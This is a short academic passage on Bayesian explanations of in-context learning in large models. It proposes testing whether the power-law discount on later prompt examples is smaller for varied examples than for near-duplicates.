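Bayesian accounts of large models have needed more adjustments, such as the power law that makes later examples in a prompt count for less. Griffiths and colleagues concede that a suitable adjustment can save any hypothesis, but an adjustment can also lead to a new prediction. If later examples count for less because they repeat what earlier ones showed, the discount should be smaller for 64 varied examples than for 64 near-copies. A researcher could test this by fitting the exponent $\alpha$ separately to each kind of prompt. If $\alpha$ were not lower for varied examples, the Bayesian explanation of the discount would be wrong, even if the curve fitted well.
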